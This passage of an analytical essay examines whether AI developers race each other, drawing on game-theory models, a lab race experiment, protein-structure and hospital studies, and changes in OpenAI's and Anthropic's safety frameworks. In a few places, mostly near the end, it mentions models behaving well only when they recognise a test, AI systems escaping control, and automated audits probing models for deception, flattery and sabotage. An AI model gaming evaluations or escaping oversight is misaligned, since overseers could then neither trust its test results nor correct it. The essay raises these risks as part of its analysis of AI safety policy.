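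A story can be true even if the people telling it have an interest in it. These sources are less independent of each other than they may seem, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China article and the research behind the Transformer article. Public plans also can't rule out a secret programme. The lack of centralised computing power is stronger evidence than the wording of the plans, because it concerns what the government has done rather than what it has announced.

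Even if the argument is right about China, AI companies may still be racing each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that American companies are racing to AGI and use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. That race can leave less time for alignment work whatever China intends.

For an American company considering a pause, China's intentions also matter less than how fast Chinese developers could catch up. A developer that only wants to sell good, cheap models can still overtake a leader that stops for long enough. But if it relies on copying the leader, it will slow down when there is less to copy.

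### How talk of a race can start one

A false story about a race can become true if people act on it. When racing and pacing are both equilibria, companies' expectations of each other decide which one they reach. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Racing to Ruin* by letting each company suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. In their model, even companies that would always rather stop if their rivals did will race until disaster strikes if trust is low enough. With more trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. With a great deal of trust, endless racing between rational companies becomes unlikely.

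Public statements in September 2026 gave the United States and China little reason to trust each other. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* article reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. China dismissed American companies' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". In his essay calling for pacing, Amodei had also warned that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger.

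The US and Chinese governments have acted less consistently. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, for example by allowing conditional exports of Nvidia's H200, and they take this as a sign that it had not consistently acted as if it were in a race. The two governments were considering official talks about AI in spring 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Transformer. China's 2025 plan for AI governance also called for international cooperation and common technical standards. This evidence makes it harder to believe that either government would refuse to slow down no matter what, though none of it amounts to restraint.

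### Close competition and the value of being first

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 within a few percent of the leading American ones at the time. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. A gap of a few percent on a test doesn't convert directly into a lead in months, and OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most users do. Still, both figures are consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead.

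Developers can compete closely without being in a race. Among users of the coding tool Cursor, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. If customers switch that easily, a company that releases a model a month late can win them back with its next one. The frequent switching shows how close the rivals are, but it also suggests that they have less to gain from being first.

A Lawfare article similarly argues that AI competition has no finish line. This describes the current market well, but there would be a finish line if a takeoff made a small lead permanent. We can't tell from customers' habits in 2025 whether such a takeoff will happen.

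### When racing is against a developer's own interest

Some critics accept that developers are competing but deny that a developer gains by racing. The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI is not an arms race. In an arms race, the side that builds more weapons can at least hope to win. But if uncontrolled AI could end up in charge, whoever builds it first may lose along with everyone else, so hurrying may be a mistake even for a selfish developer.

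Whether it is a mistake depends on how much danger a developer's own restraint removes. Suppose that racing raises its chance of being first from 30 to 60 percent, but also raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 40 percent. Its own success is worth 1, a rival's success is worth *v* to it, and a disaster is worth nothing. The developer can then expect:

- if it is careful, 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7*v*)
- if it races, 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*)

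Being careful is better if *v* is more than about 0.23, so racing makes sense only if a developer considers a rival's safe AI almost worthless.

Now suppose that a developer's rivals race whatever it does, so that its own care lowers the chance of disaster only from 40 to 35 percent. Being careful is then better only if *v* is more than about 0.77. Grace's argument is strong when rivals would slow down too, or when one developer causes most of the danger, and much weaker when neither is true.

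Supporters of racing also argue that a lead can provide time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on alignment during an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China wouldn't attack before the United States reached superintelligence. They also doubt that the US government would use its lead for safety, because the Trump administration had shown little concern about alignment.

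Racing can also fail to produce the lead that is supposed to leave time for safety work. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* gives the example of the space race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union kept trying to outdo each other. An effort that looks worthwhile on its own can lose its value once rivals respond. If an American programme gained six months but alarmed China into a programme that closed the gap by five, the United States would have only one extra month for alignment work. Both countries would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

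## What experiments with people and evidence from other fields show

Formal race models are built on the assumption that people become less careful when a rival might beat them. Researchers can look for evidence on this by watching how people behave in small artificial races and by measuring quality in fields where some people face more competition than others. They can't run the same experiment on AI companies, because nobody can repeat that contest without the rivals.

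### A race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of online volunteers acted as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

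An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in each round, whatever the other player did. But it raised the risk of a setback, in which a winner lost everything. Only winners faced this risk, which was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had made three unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 20 percent risk of a setback.

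These rules make it tempting to play unsafely in just one round. The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe.

| Maximum risk | Safe throughout | One unsafe move | Unsafe throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

One unsafe move is enough to win, but the other player can make one too. Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 percent hardly makes such a move less attractive.

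Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group. Those who had picked riskier gambles in an earlier task were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

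The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first participants behaved. Its members chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is barely significant in a simple comparison and not significant in the regressions. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69 percent of the participants in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

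### Copying a rival and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to match each other. In one regression, an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round multiplies a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4 (coefficient 0.863). That would raise an even chance of choosing unsafe development to 70 percent.

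The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. For players whose own last move was safe, the coefficient is 0.64 in a fuller version of the regression but 0.28 in the preregistered type of model, where it is not quite significant (p = 0.057). The preregistered model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the larger estimate may come from lasting differences between pairs. The researchers warn against interpreting these coefficients as the effect of one move on the next, because everything earlier in the race influences both players.

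The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, being a step further ahead has a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), but this applies only if both players have just played safe. Without a control for the player's first move, it is no longer significant (p = 0.113). Adding the coefficients for the other cases gives a mixed picture:

| Player's last move | Opponent's last move | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step further behind |
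|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +34% |
| Safe | Unsafe | +8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | −16% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −19% |

Falling behind is associated with more risk-taking among players who have just been careful, but with less among those who have just taken a risk. The game's rules may also explain part of this pattern. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is certain to lose can choose unsafe development at no risk and earn 1.4 extra points each time. In reality, an AI company in second place can still cause a disaster.

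Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, the best strategy is to always be unsafe. At 60 percent, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it is to start safe and then copy. The model matches participants' behaviour only if it includes a good deal of randomness.

### What the experiment leaves out

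Every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. Measuring that would take a comparison group of people who worked alone or had less to gain from winning. Some participants might have chosen unsafe development even without a rival, because it paid more in every round.

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019), Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex had people play a laboratory game in which they gathered evidence before guessing an answer. Those who competed to answer first gathered less evidence and guessed less accurately than those who did not compete. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite contest experiments in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize, though the results varied with the rules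 and the participants.

Also, a setback in the AI race experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI company would hurt its rivals and the public too. People might be less careful with a danger that falls mostly on others, or more careful because they don't want to harm anyone, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

Playing about nine rounds for a £2 prize is very different from running a company with investors, a reputation and thousands of employees. Still, players were more likely to play safe if they had just seen their opponent do so. This tendency to match a rival is the most useful result for AI, because it fits Fudenberg and Koh's argument that companies can hold back on condition that others do. But the players could see every move their opponent made, whereas AI companies do much of their work in private.

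### Scientists who race to publish

The closest large-scale evidence that rivalry shortens careful work comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In the most common method, scientists grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and adjust a model of the molecule until it fits the data. Scientists get a more accurate structure if they grow better crystals and spend longer adjusting the model, but if they take too long, another team may publish first.

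Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, analysed 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that holds nearly all such structures. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and submitting the structure. For quality, they combined three scores: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the structure fits data the scientists had set aside, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists can't inflate them.

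Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if the second had already submitted the same or a nearly identical protein by the time the first team's structure became public. But scientists who fear a rival hurry whether or not one exists. So for most of the analysis, Hill and Stein used a protein's potential as a proxy for competition. Potential is the number of citations they would expect from facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein comes from and how many papers already discuss it.

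Proteins near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Scientists finished their work on the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Quality might fall for promising proteins because they are harder to work on. Adjusting for the proteins' size changed the results little, but size doesn't capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many proteins as possible. These groups have less reason to race, and they publish papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If difficulty were the cause, quality should fall as much in these groups as elsewhere.

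It fell, but by much less. The groups also spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. The difference between these groups and other scientists suggests that competition cut the time spent on promising proteins by more than four months, or about a fifth, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would take an average structure to about the 34th percentile.

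Some of the time that competition saved may have come from writing, though, rather than from checking the structure. The structural genomics groups finished more than a year sooner on average than other scientists, partly because they seldom wrote a paper.

Another result fits the theory less well. When Hill and Stein compared proteins that were in a race with those that weren't, work on the raced proteins took about five months less, but its quality was practically the same (0.018 standard deviations lower, well within the margin of error). The economists explain that actual races are a noisy measure of the competition scientists expect. They therefore also used a protein's being human as an indicator of competition, since human proteins attract more rivals because of their medical uses. By this method, a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of a race goes with about two months less work and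 quality that is 0.2 standard deviations lower.

The direct estimate for speed is about 12 times smaller than the estimate from human proteins, while the one for quality is almost 400 times smaller. Noise can't fully explain this, because it should shrink both effects in about the same proportion. One possible reason is that a race only appears in the data if both teams succeed, so the raced proteins may have been easier to solve well. The comparison with structural genomics groups is more convincing than either estimate, but it too depends on promising proteins being equally difficult for both kinds of scientist.

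Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told each one that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned fewer checks, but their average score for care was only 3.4 percent lower. The difference was between 5 and 10 percent for substantial work such as repeating the main experiment. A wider survey of 8,237 scientists in several fields gave similar results, although more than nine in ten of those contacted didn't reply and the answers describe only what people think they would do.

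### From proteins to AI models

According to Hill and Stein, rushing lowers quality when quality comes from steady effort rather than unpredictable breakthroughs. Much safety testing is steady effort, so a company that stops a two-month test after one month will usually learn less from it. Hill and Stein's finding is less relevant to the search for a new alignment method, where an extra month may produce nothing or a breakthrough.

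The consequences of a poor result also differ from those in AI. Later teams improved many of the rushed structures, which closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total. The lasting damage from competition was therefore mainly wasted time and money, whereas repeat work couldn't undo an irreversible AI catastrophe.

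Winning the protein race brought a fairly modest reward. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Scientists expected a beaten project to receive 59 percent fewer citations, nearly three times the real penalty, according to a passage from Kellogg Insight (2025) quoted by iSchools. They may therefore have hurried partly because they overestimated the penalty for losing. AI companies could likewise be overestimating the value of being first, unless a small lead does become permanent.

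Structural biologists once limited these races by custom. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone. As the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained, the custom became too hard to enforce, and scientists now keep their projects secret. An informal promise among a few AI companies could break down in the same way when new competitors arrive.

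### Simulated AI races

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies racing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, but conference games had up to 60. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

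In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play companies. In each turn, a team divides its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's technology. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, including how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be.

Several patterns recurred across the games. Players made international agreements that later came under strain. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could respond, and governments mostly adopted policies in reaction to problems that had already appeared.

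These patterns are weak evidence about what real companies would do. The game's creators designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it's unsurprising that companies usually did. The findings came from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped create the game, decided the outcomes and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The game had no version without a race for comparison.

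The players were unusually well informed, since at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. This makes their moves more realistic than those of random volunteers, but many of them already worried about AI races before playing. The games are better for finding problems a plan has overlooked than for estimating how likely those problems are. For example, a government considering a treaty could use a game to see how players try to get around it.

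### When competition saved lives

Competition can also make people more careful. In 2006, the English government let patients choose between hospitals for planned treatment. It also fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals couldn't compete on price. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals that had many rivals nearby with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. At hospitals with more rivals, death rates fell more and patients went home sooner, without any increase in spending.

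The study is persuasive because the government changed the rules everywhere at once, but how much competition each hospital faced depended on how many others were nearby. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of competition from improvements that reached every hospital, such as better drugs.

Competition had the opposite effect on English hospitals in the 1990s, when they could negotiate prices. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that competition shortened waiting times but raised death rates after heart attacks. Buyers could easily see waiting times, but hospitals' death rates weren't public for most of that decade, so hospitals had a reason to shorten waits at the expense of quality that buyers couldn't see.

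AI companies' customers notice when a coding agent deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. For hidden faults like this, AI companies are closer to the hospitals of the 1990s. Publishing reliable test results could help if the tests measure the danger and companies can't train their models merely to pass them.

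Hospitals also have less reason to cut corners than companies in a winner-take-all race. A hospital that improves its care a month after its neighbour may lose some patients that month, but it can win others later.

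## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

AI companies largely decide for themselves how much to reveal about their safety work. The evidence on how they respond to rivals therefore comes mostly from press reports, the companies' own policies, and decisions that outsiders can see, such as release dates.

This evidence seldom shows that competition caused a change. While they competed, companies also automated many of their tests, released smaller updates more often and built models close to danger thresholds that nobody can measure precisely. Any of these could lead a company to test for less time or rewrite a promise. A company's statement that it acted because of its rivals is useful evidence of the cause, though the company may prefer that explanation to a less flattering one.

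### From months of testing to days

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Chivers (2025) wrote in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* that the news raised fears of a race towards powerful AI without proper safeguards.

Four days later, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy on the risk of severe harm from its models. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still do "deep dives" to make sure those tests measured the right things.

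Automated tests and smaller updates would both shorten the testing of each release, even without competition. A program can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight, which would take people weeks. A company that tests four small updates for three weeks each spends as long on testing as one that tests a single large release for 12 weeks, but none of the four tests would be long enough to reveal a fault that takes a month to appear.

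If automation fully explained the shorter testing time, OpenAI would still give experts as much time as before to look for dangers that no automated test covers. The reported fall from months to days doesn't separate the experts' work from the automated tests, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from efficiency.

Faster tests can't explain some of the other changes that month. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. Skipping the report may have been reasonable if GPT-4.1 added little risk, but outsiders couldn't judge that without one.

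Anthropic's experience shows more clearly what hurried testing can miss. Its first safety policy, from 2023, required comprehensive evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months because the old one had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic also reported that finishing its latest evaluations three days late had improved their quality. Some had still left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, without which a test can underestimate what a model can do.

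Anthropic's own policy set the three-month deadline, so this is evidence that haste harms testing, but not that rivals caused the haste. A fixed interval also covers more progress when development speeds up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's benchmark estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. At that pace, a model improves as much in six months as it used to in more than eleven.

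Outside checks in 2026 took longer than a few days, but they didn't always come before the decisions they concerned. Anthropic published a risk report in August, and METR published its review of one section about 12 weeks later, when the July models covered were 16 weeks old. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days and will try to move towards finishing such reviews before its board considers a report. These periods are for reviewing a company's arguments, so they aren't comparable with the days or months OpenAI gave its testers.

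### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

In the same 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its safeguard requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Those requirements depend on a model's capability level. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. For a model with Critical capability, which could open up entirely new routes, it also needs safeguards during development.

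The company set four conditions for the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. But the clause shows only that OpenAI expected its rivals' behaviour to affect how strict it could be, not that it had lowered any safeguard for that reason.

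The condition about overall risk makes more sense for safeguards against misuse than for safeguards against misalignment. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10 percent chance that someone will use it to cause a disaster. Anyone who wants to cause one can already use that model, so a second unprotected model might raise the chance only to 11 percent. But if the danger is that a system escapes control by itself, two systems with independent risks of 10 percent each create a combined risk of 19 percent, so a rival's carelessness is a weaker excuse for relaxing safeguards.

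The promise to stay more protective than competitors limits how far standards could fall. If two companies both followed it, neither could set standards below the other's. Both could still lower their standards almost to the level of a third company that made no such promise, much as a laggard determines how careful the leader is in Armstrong's model.

OpenAI promised to publicly announce any use of the clause. It also expected to keep revising the framework, so the 2025 wording may no longer be current.

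Another change in the framework is harder to link to competition. OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade people, which could be used to swing an election, for example. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company was simply seeking revenue. But a safety researcher at another organisation told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, which would be true even without competition.

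### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this kind. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It removed that promise in February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

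Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

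This is the most direct evidence that rivalry changed a company's safety policy. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it described had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected a pause to make it lose ground, before any pause had done so.

Anthropic also cited three other problems: governments were slow to act, one company might be unable to provide some safeguards alone, and the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. A company without rivals could have faced all three. It would have lost time and revenue by pausing, but it would not have fallen behind competitors. Competition therefore helps explain why Anthropic preferred a new policy to a possible pause more than why a pause might have become necessary.

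The timing of Anthropic's policy change suggests that the old thresholds played a part in it. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a special safety case for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

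Williams and Freund describe how the thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed one, since crossing it could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This incentive grew stronger as rivals got closer, because Anthropic then had more to lose from a pause. Separating the threshold from the pause made it easier for the company to be honest about what its models could do, but it also removed a reason to stop.

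Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked because it had an exception. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By April 2025, both leading companies had therefore made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did.

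Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they note that Anthropic kept all its safeguards. If they were right, the new policy changed the company's likely behavior less than the headlines suggested. Still, breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation, and a company that stopped at great expense might have convinced governments that the danger was serious. A company that reports high risk but justifies deployment is unlikely to convince them.

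### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix to its current policy, Anthropic says when it will still delay AI development or deployment. These promises cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
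| Rivals are close, and all have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Rivals are close, and at least one lacks strong safeguards | Nothing about delay |

The last row describes the race in the formal models, in which a careful developer has careless rivals close behind it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in that case, but doesn't promise one. The other two rows apply only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence, so it has no obligation to wait if it can't tell what its rivals are doing.

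The second promise is less likely to apply when there are more competitors. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 80 percent with one rival and 41 percent with four.

Conditional promises could help companies hold back together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the result depends partly on the safeguards each company starts with. Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals fell short. Under the new one, it begins with weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. If every developer followed the old rule, all would begin with strict safeguards and none would have a reason to relax them. If they all followed the new rule and none had a clear lead, all would begin with weaker safeguards, and each could wait for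 the others to strengthen theirs first.

It is unclear whether the promises already apply. Anthropic considers the threshold passed if the pace of progress doubles, AI plausibly caused much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the pace is 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, so it may or may not have doubled. Anthropic has also revised its definition of the threshold twice since February, saying that the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement is hard to pin down.

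### Speeding up while calling for a slowdown

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in an essay that appeared on 12 September. Less than two months later, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The estimate can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after the essay, though the contrast looks like hypocrisy when the two are reported together, as Chan and Huamani did. METR compared roughly the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its work at the company ended on 29 October, so less than seven weeks of that past year came after the essay.

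It does show that the company had been accelerating for much of the year before he asked. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would do this if it preferred a common slowdown but didn't want to slow down alone, and so would a company that simply wanted to grow before its stock market launch.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted faster progress. The company could have used its more productive researchers to do more safety work instead. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR reached a conclusion. METR has therefore not verified the company's figures for the split.

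Competition also affects companies differently. The Information reported that OpenAI moved staff to improve ChatGPT and its image generation in response to Google's success with its latest AI. It did not report that safety teams lost anyone. Amodei said Anthropic could worry less about this "back-and-forth" because it sells mainly to businesses. If he was right, rivals' product launches explain little of Anthropic's speed. But Anthropic had METR withhold details that might help other developers, so it did care about keeping its advantage.

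New models have also followed one another quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI already had a successor, which it delayed. Faster research can shorten release cycles and testing time just as competition can. If AI doubles the speed of research, a company can release equally large improvements twice as often. If the company always spends a quarter of each cycle on testing, shortening the cycle from four months to two cuts testing from about four weeks to two, even though the company cares as much about safety as before.

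### Models that companies held back

OpenAI has also delayed models on safety grounds. In August 2026, it paused work on GPT-6 Astra and slowed its development because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking capabilities, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). It released the model about a month later with a warning about those capabilities, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

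In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra as well. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns, and described the delay as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down.

These delays are evidence that AI companies sometimes act cautiously despite competition. OpenAI stopped for Astra even though Anthropic wasn't broadly slowing development, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported a week later. One analyst told Axios that not pausing would probably help Anthropic reach AGI first.

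But a short delay may reduce a developer's chance of winning only slightly. At the contest strength Gan assumes, if a developer arrives a month later than planned, its chance of beating an evenly matched rival falls from 50 to about 48 percent. A company might accept that and still refuse to wait a year, which would lower its chance to 29 percent. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful, since customers and governments would blame it if criminals used its model to break into computer systems. And by the time it delayed GPT-6.1, other companies were talking about slowing down, so it may have expected to lose less by waiting.

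Holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow development. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, an internal system that appeared to be more powerful than its best public model. It described this as standard practice, because it trains many experimental versions that it never means to sell. Employees were already using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. Withholding the model prevented customers from misusing it, but the company could still use it to build the next one. Delaying internal use therefore matters more than delaying sales if the aim is to gain time for alignment work.

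### Safeguards that rivals copied

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others left OpenAI in 2020 and went on to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products over safety, according to Fortune. Their departure is evidence of what some well-informed employees believed, but not of how many colleagues agreed. It also gave OpenAI a new competitor, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms take less care when an industry is divided among more of them.

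Anthropic hoped its example would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with such a framework.

Some companies copied safeguards as well as documents. Anthropic's policy required it to protect its more capable models against people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It developed classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It switched on the full set of protections in May 2025, and some other companies have since added similar classifiers against biological weapons.

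Anthropic says its policy made it build these safeguards sooner, which is plausible because it couldn't launch certain models without them. The pressure to release sped up safety work, since finishing the safeguard was the quickest way to launch. This only happens if the company believes it can't launch without the safeguard, which depends on the kind of promise that Anthropic later weakened.

Anthropic's influence on other companies is hard to establish. They may have adopted similar measures because they faced similar dangers or expected laws to require them. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's example may have helped shape those rules too. The similarity of the companies' classifiers is better evidence of copying than the similarity of their frameworks, but engineers at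 several companies could have had the same idea independently.

The race to the top has so far involved safeguards that companies could afford. Anthropic says it introduced protections against the use of its models for weapons at reasonable cost, but that this may not be possible for the stronger protections it expects to need. In its current policy, it promises a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard only if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. It doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

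Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety promises, as the volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment copied unsafe moves. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the risk reports and published safety goals that came with it.

### Whether competition has made models better aligned

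Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release better models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better tools for aligning them. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that holds realistic conversations of several turns with a model and tries to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A second model then scores the conversations.

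Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress, but Rinehart calls xAI, the developer of Grok, "a different story altogether". Jan Leike, who leads alignment at Anthropic, said the company had for the first time "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number its researchers could steadily improve.

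Competition can give companies a commercial reason to work on safety. Amodei told Fortune that businesses value trust and reliability, so Anthropic's safety work also helped it sell its models. As with English hospitals, competition probably helps most with faults that customers notice.

But the scores don't show that competition caused the improvement, which could also have come from better methods or the companies' own concern about safety. The exception, xAI, counts somewhat against Rinehart's argument because it was competing in the same market. Its case would fit some race models, in which a company in a weaker position is most tempted to take risks, but one company is weak evidence for either view.

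The scores may also improve more than the behaviour they are meant to measure. If researchers choose training methods that lower an audit score, they may select for models that recognise an audit. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. An automated auditor saves a great deal of labour, but researchers still have to check whether a good score predicts good behaviour outside tests.

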